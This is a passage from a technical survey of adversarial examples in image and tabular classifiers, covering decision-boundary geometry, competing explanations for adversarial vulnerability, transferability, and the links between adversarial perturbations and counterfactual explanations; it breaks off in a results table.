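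This is consistent with the proof that the smallest perturbation that changes the output is perpendicular to the boundary, because an attack such as PGD doesn't necessarily end at the nearest boundary point. A random line in 3,072 dimensions would typically make an angle of only about 1° with a flat boundary, so even a line that is far from perpendicular can be much closer to perpendicular than a random line.

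### Are adversarial examples isolated pockets?

Negative curvature and low persistence might suggest that adversarial examples lie in small pockets, cut off from the rest of their predicted class. If a slight change makes a network classify a cat picture as a truck, is there a continuous path from the altered picture to a picture of a real truck along which the network classifies every image as a truck?

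Fawzi and colleagues looked for such paths in CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier. Their program first tried the straight line between two images. If any point on the line had a different class, the program moved the midpoint to the nearest point it could find with the right class, then repeated the process on each half. They tested 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds: two ordinary images of the same predicted class, an ordinary image and an adversarial example, and an ordinary image and a perturbed random pattern. The program found a path for every pair, and the paths were nearly straight.

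The regions are not convex, although any two tested points in the same region were connected by a path inside it. A random mixture of two images from one region stayed in that region about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually left it.

The second kind of pair is the most direct evidence against isolated pockets. But the program checked only sampled points along each path, and the test covered only one network. A path may also exist only because the space has so many dimensions that it can go around obstacles.

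In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) tested whether decision regions have holes. They joined four images of the same predicted class into a loop and tried to stretch a surface across it without leaving the class. Where part of the surface fell in another class, their program divided that part into smaller patches and moved the stray points back into the region. It stopped when every patch either passed a check of sampled points or was smaller than half a grey level per pixel and had all four corners in the class.

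The program filled all 6,000 loops, 1,000 in each of six ImageNet classifiers. Between 58.5% and 93.5% of the loops, depending on the network, needed at least one division. In an artificial region with a known hole, the program detected the hole, by failing to fill a loop around it, when the hole's radius was at least half a grey level. It missed holes with a radius of a quarter of a grey level or less.

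This result is weak evidence about adversarial pockets, because all the loops joined ordinary images. A loop also can't detect a ball-shaped pocket of another class in three or more dimensions, because a surface that fills the loop can go around the pocket, just as a rubber band can slip off a football. Only an obstacle that extends much farther, like an endless pole in three dimensions, would keep the loop from being filled.

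Paiton and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against two older ideas, that adversarial examples are isolated and that they come from sharp protrusions of the boundary. The distance to the boundary varies smoothly between their axes, which is evidence against a collection of narrow spikes. But they measured where one first crosses the boundary when moving away from the original image, not how far the other class extends beyond that point or whether that region connects to the rest of its class.

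The findings are compatible if the region beyond the boundary is broad in some directions and thin in most others, like a sheet of paper. An input that moves within the sheet keeps the wrong class, which fits the large subspaces that Paiton and colleagues found. Random noise moves the input in all directions at once and soon pushes it off the sheet, which fits the low persistence that Bell and colleagues measured. The sheet can also join the main region of its class far away, as the paths in CaffeNet suggest. No one has tested all three properties on the same network and images.

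## Why the boundary lies so close to ordinary inputs

Image classifiers trained in the usual way get most test images right, yet nearly all the CIFAR-10 images that Paiton and colleagues tested were within an ℓ2 distance of 0.25 of a decision boundary. Researchers haven't agreed on why. Under the approximation behind DeepFool, the boundary is close when the original class's lead over a rival is small relative to how steeply that lead falls as the image changes. Most of the proposed explanations concern why the slope is so steep for changes that people barely see, even in a network that is accurate on ordinary images.

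### Many small effects that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the boundary's closeness to linearity. Their argument assumes that inputs have many entries and that networks respond almost linearly to small changes. The second assumption is plausible because designers choose components such as ReLU partly because their nearly linear behavior makes training easier. As with the linear classifier with 3,072 small weights, changing each of n entries by ε can move the score by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight, so the total effect grows with n even if ε stays fixed.

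If deep networks are close to linear, a single step along the sign of the gradient should make them misclassify inputs too. With ε = 0.1, one such step made a convolutional network misclassify 87.15% of preprocessed CIFAR-10 images, with an average probability of 96.6% on the wrong labels. Training on random changes of ±ε hardly helped a digit classifier, which still misclassified 86.2% of one-step examples, compared with 89.4% without this training. Random changes mostly cancel out, so they seldom produce difficult training examples. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that the logits changed in nearly straight segments along the attack direction, and that the wrong class had the highest logit over a wide range of step sizes.

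Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the growth of εmn proves nothing by itself, because the score may grow just as fast. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplied the number of pixels by about 50. A linear support vector machine misclassified 2.7% of the digits at both sizes, and the perturbations that changed its predictions were no harder to see in the larger images.

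But enlarging an image mostly copies its pixels, so the score grows in proportion to n, as does the attack's effect. If the extra entries were independent of each other and unrelated to the weights, the score would typically grow only with √n, and the attack's effect would outgrow it. The experiment therefore refutes the argument when n counts pixels, but not when it counts independent inputs.

Tanay and Griffin also constructed a high-dimensional problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Every image has random noise in its left half, while the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half. To reach the decision boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, and people would also call the result halfway between the classes.

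Deep networks are also less linear than the argument requires. Attacks with many small steps often succeed where a single step fails. Paiton and colleagues found 50 perpendicular perturbations per image that each changed the prediction, far more than a linear classifier with ten classes would allow.

### A boundary that leans towards the data

Tanay and Griffin argue that the boundary lies close to ordinary images because it is tilted. Images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary each image falls on, so the boundary can tilt in a direction in which images hardly vary, until it almost touches them, without causing many errors.

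Suppose each input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂. x₁ is +1 or −1 depending on the class, and x₂ is close to 0, with a standard deviation of 0.001. A classifier with the score x₁ is correct on every input, and each input is about 1 away from its boundary. A classifier with the score x₁ + 100x₂ makes practically the same predictions, because the extra term has a standard deviation of only 0.1. But its gradient is a hundred times as long, so changing x₂ by just over 0.01 flips a typical prediction.

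Overfitting could tilt a boundary in this way, because tiny variations in an otherwise useless direction may separate a few training examples that the main features can't. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images in the black-and-white problem with pure noise and trained the classifier without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). It fitted every training image, and its weight vector turned by about 87°. The classifier now had adversarial examples, with faint perturbations that looked like noise.

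They found the same pattern on MNIST 3s and 7s with seven levels of regularisation. The angle between the weight vector and the line joining the average 3 to the average 7 rose from about 4° with the strongest regularisation to 83° with the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level, so the most extreme tilts did not improve accuracy.

The right amount of regularisation protects a linear classifier only if it applies to the pixels themselves. Tanay and Griffin also rescaled the data so that every direction had the same variance, a standard preparation step. The classifier still reached a test error of 1.5%, but changes of about 10⁻¹⁸ now altered its predictions, because the rescaling had greatly magnified directions in which the digits barely differ.

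For deep networks, boundary tilting remains a hypothesis. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt, which would explain why perturbations that fool adversarially trained networks look more like parts of real images. Overfitting can't be the general cause of adversarial examples, because a network can have them even if it never sees the same training point twice.

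### Small error rates in high dimensions

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained such a network on two 500-dimensional spheres with radii of 1 and 1.3, the same spheres that Jacobsen and colleagues later used. After training on 50 million fresh points, the network made no errors on 20 million test points. An attack that moved points only along their own sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The data vary equally in every direction along the sphere, so these errors were not in a direction in which the data vary little.

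The explanation is geometric. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, nearly all of the surface is close to the equator, wherever the poles are placed. The height of a random point above the equator has a standard deviation of 1/√500, or about 0.045. A polar cap that covers 1% of the surface therefore begins at a height of 0.10 and is only about 0.10 from the equator. In three dimensions, a 1% cap begins at a height of 0.98 and is 1.27 from the equator.

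If all the errors are in a single cap, they are as far from the other points as they can be. Any model with accuracy p on the inner sphere therefore has an average distance to the nearest error of at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where n is the number of dimensions. Reducing the error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 million raises this limit only from 0.10 to 0.23. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the distance was close to the limit.

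*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) recounts a similar result for strings of n random bits. An attacker who can change a number of bits proportional to √n can raise a classifier's error rate from 1% to 50%. With 10,000 bits, about 116 changes are enough.

These theorems assume that the classifier makes some errors and that the data spread evenly over a high-dimensional space. The first condition can fail even on the spheres. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network, whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, on unlimited fresh points, and it became a perfect classifier. With only a million training points, the same network made no errors on 20 million test points, but its ellipsoid had the wrong length along more than half of its axes, so an attacker could still find errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also constructs a robust classifier for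 the two spheres. Photographs probably don't meet the second condition, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the sphere bound a warning about geometry, not a proof that robustness on real images is impossible.

Other theorems would apply even to a classifier with perfect test accuracy, and *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) treats them separately for that reason. One result, by Fawzi and colleagues, assumes that a smooth function turns a long list of normally distributed numbers into an image. For any classifier, a modest change to the list usually changes the predicted class. If a change of length 1 in the list can alter the image by at most L, the modest change above alters it by at most a small multiple of L. The result seriously limits robustness only if L is small, and nobody knows L for real photographs.

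*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) concludes that the question in its title is ill-posed. Every classification problem limits how robust a classifier can be, but the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the norm, and the exact distribution of real images is unknown. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) gives a counterexample to inevitability: people seem to classify images robustly with few errors. It proposes instead that robust classifiers may exist but take too much computation to find.

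### Faint patterns that predict the class

In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks are sensitive to faint patterns because these patterns predict the class. People ignore them, but training rewards a network for using any pattern that improves its accuracy.

An invented example shows how such patterns could bring the boundary close. Suppose an image has 3,072 entries, each the sum of random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a small signal: +0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs. A single entry predicts the class correctly 52% of the time, but a classifier that adds up all the entries is right 99.7% of the time, because the signals add up faster than the noise. Lowering every entry of a cat image by 0.1, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, turns its signal into that of a dog, and accuracy on cats falls to 0.3%. This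 happens even though the classifier hasn't overfitted and no other rule based on these entries would be more accurate on unaltered images.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by training a network on deliberately wrong labels:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a wrong label, such as "cat".
2. Add a small perturbation that makes an existing network classify the image as a cat.
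3. Label the altered image "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new network on many such images, then test it on unaltered images with their true labels.

Training a new network on these mislabelled images led to correct behaviour on clean data, according to the summary in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025). If the perturbations exploited only accidents of the existing network, the new network should have learned nothing useful about real cats. In the invented example, the new network would learn that a positive sum means "cat", which is also true of unaltered images.

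This is strong evidence that adversarial perturbations contain information about their target class. It also counts against overfitting as the only cause of tilting, because a tilt that fits chance patterns in the training set would not help classify new images. But the experiment doesn't show that perturbations consist entirely of faint patterns, or that these patterns explain the boundary's distance from ordinary inputs. Gorton and Lewis suggest another interpretation, in which a perturbation activates a mixture of useful features that interfere with one another inside the network.

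### Features that share dimensions

A network stores what it has detected in an image as a list of numbers, and researchers often treat each feature, such as "has wheels", as a direction in the space of these lists. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but a network can store more features than that by using directions that are not all perpendicular, which is called superposition. The overlaps usually do little harm because most features are absent from most images, but an attacker can activate many overlapping features at once.

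Consider a network that receives four numbers, each of which is evidence for one class. The correct class is the one with the most evidence. The network has to squeeze the four numbers into two, and stores x₁ − x₃ and x₂ − x₄. It uses these to compute the logits

$$z_1 = x_1 - x_3, \quad z_2 = x_2 - x_4, \quad z_3 = x_3 - x_1, \quad z_4 = x_4 - x_2$$

For the input (0.6, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1), the logits of classes 1 and 2 are 0.5 and 0.3, so the network correctly predicts class 1. Changing each number by 0.06, to (0.54, 0.46, 0.16, 0.04), makes the logits 0.38 and 0.42. The prediction changes to class 2, although class 1 still has the most evidence. Half of the attack's effect comes from the evidence for classes 3 and 4, which should be irrelevant. With four stored numbers instead of two, the network could represent each class separately, and the prediction would change only when the correct answer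 did.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied networks of this kind. They proved that the most effective ℓ2 perturbation from class j to class k is proportional to

$$W_e^{\mathsf T}(w_k - w_j)$$

where $W_e$ is the matrix that compresses the input and $w_k$ contains the weights that compute the logit of class k. They then checked whether PGD, which knows nothing of this formula, finds the same direction. With six classes in two dimensions, the cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.97, where 1 means identical. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, it was still 0.92, while random directions scored about 0. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack that left the true class unchanged.

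For vision transformers trained on photographs, the results depend on how tightly the network must pack its features. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the final classification and used the final weights to predict how an attack would affect the logits of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer, but only 0.16 with ten dimensions. The two-dimensional networks were 58.7% accurate, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional ones. Overlap between classes in the last layer therefore explains little about attacks on the more accurate networks. Stronger weight decay, a common form of regularisation, raised the correlation without a narrow layer, because it made the network use fewer dimensions.

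Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis suggest that it may be the main cause. They trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. The rarer the features were in the training data, the more of them the networks stored in superposition, and the more vulnerable the networks became. Vulnerability dipped, however, where pairs of features shared a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In one comparison, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one.

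Nobody can count the features of a real network directly, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly in ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a network's internal activity from a few features at a time. Reconstruction was more accurate for versions of ResNet18 that had been through stronger adversarial training, and Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition. They had no way to change superposition in ResNet18, so they could not test whether doing so would affect robustness.

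A plausible alternative to their interpretation is that adversarial training makes a network ignore faint patterns, as Ilyas and colleagues' account implies. The network would then have fewer features to store, and an autoencoder would reconstruct them more easily. The ResNet18 result fits both interpretations, as does the finding that PGD raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351.

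### Why adversarial examples transfer

Szegedy and colleagues found that networks often misclassify adversarial examples made for other networks. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked an ensemble of twelve digit classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of the examples designed against all twelve networks and 87.9% of those designed against just one.

Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier. When a deep network and a linear one both misclassified an adversarial example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The deep network and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds only to inputs near a learned centre, did so 54.3% of the time. Shared linear behaviour explains many of the shared errors, but not all. Faint patterns in the data would also produce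 shared errors, because training on that data pushes every network towards learning them.

In Stevinson and colleagues' account, an attack transfers if two networks arrange their features in similar ways. The arrangements don't have to be identical. If one is a rotation of the other, the angles between features are the same, and so are the most effective perturbations. Their toy task allowed them to control this similarity through the training data:

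| Relation between inputs in the training data | Arrangement in different networks | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | varied freely | 5% |
| Active in pairs | partly the same | 33% |
| Neighbouring classes often active together | almost the same | 98% |

These attacks transferred between networks because correlations in the data made the networks arrange their features in similar ways. Vision transformers trained from different random seeds also developed similar overlaps between features. Ilyas and colleagues also trace transfer to the training data, but they attribute it to faint patterns that predict the class rather than to correlations that determine which features overlap.

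### How much of the input space looks like a cat?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, start from the size of the decision regions. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to c with a probability above 0.9:

$$\text{PM}_c = \{\, x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9 \,\}$$

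To sample from this set, they start from an image of random noise and follow the gradient until the probability passes 0.9. They then measure how many dimensions the samples spread over with the participation ratio,

$$d_{\text{PR}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where each λ is the samples' variance along one of their principal directions. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k.

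For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the manifolds had about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072. Photographs of a single class had about 10 by the same measure and about 20 by another, which compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set that extends in nearly every dimension must pass close to every image, so any picture of a dog is close to an input that the network confidently classifies as a cat.

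If so, more robust networks should have manifolds with fewer dimensions, and these should be farther from a random image. Both patterns held across 18 networks whose robust accuracy ranged from 0% to more than 70%. Even the most robust networks had manifolds of about 250 dimensions. In one network with a robust accuracy of 71.07%, three classes had unusually low dimensions, between 80 and 140. The samples for these classes looked recognisably like a horse, a dog and a deer, while nearly all other samples looked like noise.

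The pattern is only a correlation, because nobody trained these networks to have manifolds with fewer dimensions. Adversarial training could have moved the boundaries away from the images and lowered the dimension as a side effect.

The starting points also influence the result. A million images of pure random noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change to the noise, the samples will still be almost pure noise and have almost the same ratio. The figure of 3,060 may therefore mainly show that a tiny change is enough. High dimension and short distance would then partly measure the same thing, which makes their correlation less surprising. For one class, trucks, Salvatore and colleagues also measured the distance from photographs. These distances were slightly shorter than those from noise, and the two sets of distances were strongly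 correlated across networks.

The threshold of 0.9 also skews the comparison. Ordinary networks often give their correct answers a probability of 95% or more, but robust networks typically give theirs only 60% to 70%. A robust network's manifold therefore excludes most photographs of the class, and the search has to go farther to reach it. Halving a network's logits would lower its confidence and shrink the manifold without moving the decision boundary. A fairer comparison would first rescale each network's logits so that all the networks were equally confident on test images.

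Salvatore and colleagues model the manifold as a randomly positioned d-dimensional ellipsoid to estimate how distance depends on dimension. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is roughly (D − d)/6, where D = 3,072 is the dimension of the input space, plus a term that depends on the ellipsoid's width. As d rises to D, the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50. This is still a distance of about 7.1, while an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 change of at most 1.74. The model reproduces the trend, but the distances it predicts are too large to explain adversarial examples.

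The ellipsoid also has no thickness in the missing dimensions, whereas a real perceptual manifold always has some. A network's probabilities change continuously, so if they are above 0.9 at one image, they are above 0.9 at all images close enough to it. Strictly speaking, every non-empty perceptual manifold therefore has 3,072 dimensions, however robust the network. The set of images that people recognise as cats also has 3,072 dimensions, because a slight change to any pixel leaves a cat recognisable. The figure of 10 describes a collection of cat photographs, not this larger set, so it isn't a fair standard for the network.

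Goodfellow and colleagues found in 2014 that ordinary networks confidently recognise objects in noise. One of their CIFAR-10 networks gave some class a probability above 50% for 93.4% of random noise images. But a model can assign low confidence to noise and still have a boundary close to ordinary inputs. Their RBF network gave no class more than 50% on any of 10,000 noise images, yet it misclassified 55.4% of MNIST digits under a one-step attack with ε = 0.25. Its average confidence in those errors was only 1.2%, far too low for the misclassified images to lie in a perceptual manifold.

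### Which explanations can be true together

Linearity, tilting, faint patterns and superposition can all make the gradient steep in the same network. Linearity lets small changes add up. The boundary may tilt in a direction that contains a faint but predictive pattern. Superposition makes the network respond to features that are irrelevant to the decision. The sphere theorem is compatible with all of these, because it limits how far away errors can be, whatever causes them.

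Researchers disagree mainly about which cause matters most. To compare faint patterns with superposition, they could train networks with different amounts of room for features on the same images, so that the faint patterns available to each network are the same, then compare boundary distances among networks with equal accuracy. As room increases, the boundary should move away from the images if superposition is the main cause, but stay about as close if faint patterns are. Stevinson and colleagues partly tested this with narrow layers, but these control the room only in the last part of the network, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 varied widely. A network with more room might also learn more faint patterns, which researchers could check by, for example, repeating the wrong-label experiment with each network's perturbations.

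To test whether the high dimension of perceptual manifolds causes fragility, researchers could instead train a network to be unsure about altered noise, without showing it any perturbed photographs. After matching its confidence to that of an ordinary network, they could confirm that its manifolds have fewer dimensions and then measure how far photographs are from the boundary. If the distance doesn't increase, the high dimension is a symptom of fragility and not its cause. Training on plain random noise would not be enough, because Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to reject such noise completely, and a single gradient step still turned noise into images that fooled the network.

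## Output-changing perturbations as explanations of a prediction

A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the model's output to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, introduce the idea with a bank whose model refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year. The bank tells her that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. Wachter et al. propose giving such an explanation to everyone who receives an automated decision, to help people understand the decision, contest it or get a better one next time. The explanation doesn't require the bank to reveal how its model works or the applicant to understand it.

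The extra £15,000 is a perturbation that changes the output, just as an adversarial perturbation does.

### The same search as an attack

To find a counterfactual x′ for an input x, Wachter and colleagues choose a target score t and minimise

$$\lambda\,\big(s(x')-t\big)^2 + d(x,x')$$

where s is the model's score and d is a distance. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises moving far from the original. They solve the problem repeatedly with a larger λ each time, until the score is close enough to t. Szegedy and colleagues searched for adversarial images by minimising the same kind of sum.

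For a linear model, the explanation and the attack can be exactly the same vector. Suppose a model approves loans with a score of at least 0, and an applicant scores −1. One unit more income adds 0.5 to the score, one unit more savings adds 0.4, and one unit more time in the current job adds 0.3, where a unit is the amount by which that feature typically varies between applicants. If d is the squared ℓ2 distance and w is the list of weights, the minimum is at

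$$\delta = \frac{\lambda\,(t-s)}{1+\lambda\|w\|_2^2}\; w$$

With t = 0 and λ = 2, this gives changes of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 units, which raise the score only to −0.5. As λ grows, the changes approach DeepFool's step of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 units, which brings the score to 0.

In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identify conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent. They also derive upper bounds on the distance between the two kinds of methods' solutions and check these bounds on real datasets.

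Wachter and colleagues call an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name", but they point out two differences in practice. Attacks usually change many features slightly, while a useful explanation changes only a few. In the loan example, the smallest change in the ℓ1 norm, which sums the sizes of the individual changes, changes only income, by two units. That is much easier to explain than three fractional changes. Attacks on images also tend to produce inputs slightly unlike any real image, while an explanation should describe something that could happen.

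### Is the difference mathematical?

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, and that the difference lies in what the inputs mean. People use concepts such as income, but not the brightness of a single pixel, to explain things to each other. Browne and Swift reject the choice of distance as the difference, because a badly chosen distance may make an explanation less relevant but still produces an explanation. They also reject real-world feasibility, because attackers can carry out some attacks in the real world.

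Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, replies that researchers have produced meaningful counterfactuals for images and adversarial examples for tables of named features. He proposes two formal differences instead. A counterfactual is the closest input that gets a different prediction, whether or not that prediction is right. An adversarial input only has to be within ε of the original, but the model must classify it wrongly:

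$$f(x') \ne f(x) \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') \ne c(x')$$

where c(x′) is the true label of the altered input. A perfect classifier, such as the earlier one with its threshold at exactly 0, therefore has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples.

This refutes the claim that the two are always the same thing. But the minimisation doesn't include the true label c(x′), so someone has to supply it from outside the model to determine which of the two the search has found. Anyone can label a handwritten digit, but for a loan the true label might be whether a slightly richer version of the applicant would repay, which nobody knows. Freiesleben accepts that an input with no true label can't be adversarial under his definition. His distinction is therefore clear for digits but hard to apply to loans, the standard example of counterfactual explanation.

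Whether a change to the input counts as an attack or an explanation also depends on how it is used. In another of Freiesleben's examples, an applicant gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has. The bank would call this an attack. If one of the bank's own engineers found the same change, it would be a useful explanation, because it would show that the model's decision depends on the number of pets.

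His account also suggests why the same search tends to explain loan decisions but fool image classifiers. Real images of different classes are far apart, so the nearest input with a different prediction is usually unlike anything in the training data, and the model is unreliable on such inputs. Loan applications have fewer features, the relations between them are simpler, and people who generate explanations often add constraints that keep the altered application realistic.

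Freiesleben also requires a counterfactual to be as close as possible, which is meant to exclude irrelevant changes. Suppose a higher salary alone would get the applicant her loan, but the explanation says she would have got it with a higher salary and as a man. She would wrongly conclude that her gender counted against her. A weaker condition, that undoing any one of the listed changes must bring back the refusal, would also prevent this. This condition would allow several explanations at different distances, which Wachter and colleagues often prefer to a single closest one.

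### From a changed output to a reason

The statement "with £45,000 you would have got the loan" can be true of the model without settling whether low income was the reason for the refusal.

The choice of distance can decide which feature the explanation names. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their previous grade-point average, their entrance exam score and their race. For each student, they asked what would have to change for the network to predict an average grade. One white student had a grade-point average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. The answer for this student depended on the distance:

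| Distance | Grade-point average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Squared ℓ2 | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared ℓ2, adjusted for each feature's spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| ℓ1, adjusted for each feature's spread | 2.7 | 34.9 |

The first answer changes the student's earlier grades to an impossible average, since the usual American scale ends at 4. The last changes only the exam score. The network and the student are the same in every row. Before the researchers restricted race to 0 (white) or 1 (Black), the search with the first distance had also set this student's race to −1.0, a meaningless value.

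A feature can also matter without appearing in the explanation. With the adjusted ℓ1 distance, the explanations for two Black students reached an average prediction by raising the exam score and changing the student's race to white. The explanations for three white students changed only the exam score. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual that changes race is evidence that the decision depends on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. They expect large-scale statistical analysis to be better than individual explanations at finding systematic bias.

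Changing one feature at a time can miss causes. Suppose a model refuses anyone who has an unpaid debt or earns less than £20,000, and an applicant has an unpaid debt and earns £15,000. Clearing the debt or raising the income alone would not change the decision, because the remaining problem is enough for a refusal. Only a search that changes both features finds the explanation. If the model instead approves anyone with a high income or large savings, a person with neither has two ways to get approval, and calling either the low income or the small savings "the reason" for the refusal is arbitrary.

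One prediction can have several equally good explanations. Freiesleben calls this the Rashomon effect and notes that the explanations are often incompatible. The problem is worse for photographs, since Paiton and colleagues found 50 mutually perpendicular perturbations per image that each changed the output. The smallest of them may be a faint pattern that no person can see or name. An engineer can still learn something true about the model from it, but the person affected by the prediction can't check it or act on it.

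Advice about the future also depends on facts outside the model. An applicant may need five years to raise her salary, and by then, as Freiesleben points out, the bank may refuse her because of her age or use a different model. The method of Wachter and colleagues ignores connections between features, such as the one between salary and age. They defend this partly because counterfactuals can also help check for mistakes in the data. If the bank recorded an income of £30,000 when the applicant really earns £45,000, the explanation shows that correcting the record would change the decision, whatever causes incomes to rise.

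### Combining many flips into one linear model

A local surrogate is a simple model that approximates a complicated one near a single input. LIME, a popular method, changes the input at random, records the complicated model's predictions, and fits a linear model to them, giving more weight to points near the input. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. If the input is far from the decision boundary, the nearby points may all get the same class, and the linear model may not match the boundary.

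Khadka, Shree and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, use adversarial attacks to collect points near the boundary instead:

1. Sample 150 neighbours of the input by adding random noise with an ℓ2 length of at most 0.2.
2. Attack each neighbour until its predicted class changes.
3. Attack the resulting point until the prediction changes back to the neighbour's class. The two attacked points are now on opposite sides of the boundary.
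4. Fit a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, to the 150 pairs.

If the boundary is flat and the pairs are close to it, the fitted weights should be roughly perpendicular to the boundary, which is also the direction of the smallest ℓ2 flip. The method thus uses many flips to estimate the direction that a single exact smallest flip would give. But a pair brackets the boundary tightly only if both attacks stop soon after crossing it. Two of the four versions of ABLE use PGD and its one-step relative, FGSM, which are fixed-budget attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Siedel and colleagues found that the toolbox's PGD keeps going after the class has changed.

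Khadka and colleagues tested ABLE on six public datasets: credit defaults, adult incomes, breast cancer, mushrooms, car evaluations and forest cover. They trained three models on each dataset, a plain network with two hidden layers and two models designed for tabular data, TabNet and TabTransformer. They explained the predictions for 100 random test inputs per dataset and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds.

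They measured fidelity with R², which is 1 if the surrogate reproduces the original model's probabilities exactly and 0 if it does no better than always predicting their average. To measure stability, they changed the input slightly and compared the five most important features before and after. The stability score is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists that share four features score 4/6, or 0.67.

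| Method | Average fidelity | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| ABLE with PGD | 0.906 | 0.915 |
| ABLE with a version of DeepFool | 0.898 | 0.928 |
| ABLE with FGSM | 0.880 | 0.932 |
| ABLE with HopSkipJump, which needs no gradients | 0.831 | 0.901 |
| LIME | 0.502 | 0.878 |
| GLIME | 0.502 | 0.903 |
| US-LIME | 0.516 | 0.880 |
| CALIME | 0.612 | 0.435 |

The best of ABLE's four versions had higher fidelity than all four rivals on 16 of the 18 models, and ABLE with PGD alone did on 15. ABLE's advantage in stability was smaller. Khadka and colleagues count it as best in 12 cases, but four of these are ties, so it won eight and lost six. On average, the version with HopSkipJump was slightly less stable than GLIME. The car dataset has only six features, so any two lists of five features share at least four, and no method could have a stability score below 0.67 on it.

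The fidelity scores are also less comparable than they look, because Khadka and colleagues tested each rival on points from its own neighbourhood, which makes the test harder for methods that sample from a wider area. They also chose ABLE's radius and number of neighbours after comparing fidelity on the same six datasets. The test points surround the original input, so a high R² doesn't directly show that the surrogate matches the boundary, as ABLE intends. Testing all the methods on one shared set of points close to the boundary would measure that match directly.

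### Does robust training make counterfactuals more plausible?

A counterfactual is plausible if it looks like a real member of its new class. If adversarial training makes a network rely less on faint patterns, its counterfactuals should generally be more plausible.

*Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?* (Senthilkumar, 2024), a bachelor's thesis at Delft, measured this for MNIST digits and for California Housing, a table of housing data with eight features. For each dataset, Senthilkumar trained one small network in the ordinary way and three against PGD at different values of ε. He then generated counterfactuals for 100 test inputs, and repeated this five times with new inputs. The search for counterfactuals favoured inputs close to the original that the network itself treated as typical of the target class.

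In one version, the search stopped as soon as the target class had a probability above 50%. In the other, it continued until the gradient almost vanished or it had taken 1,000 steps, which usually took it well inside the target class's region. Senthilkumar measured implausibility as the average distance from a counterfactual to its 100 nearest neighbours among real examples of the target class. The distance measure differs between the two datasets, so their implausibility values aren't comparable.

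| Data and training | Accuracy, unaltered inputs | Accuracy under PGD, ε = 0.2 | Implausibility just past the boundary | Implausibility after the longer search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.1% | 0.2% | 0.437 | 0.390 |
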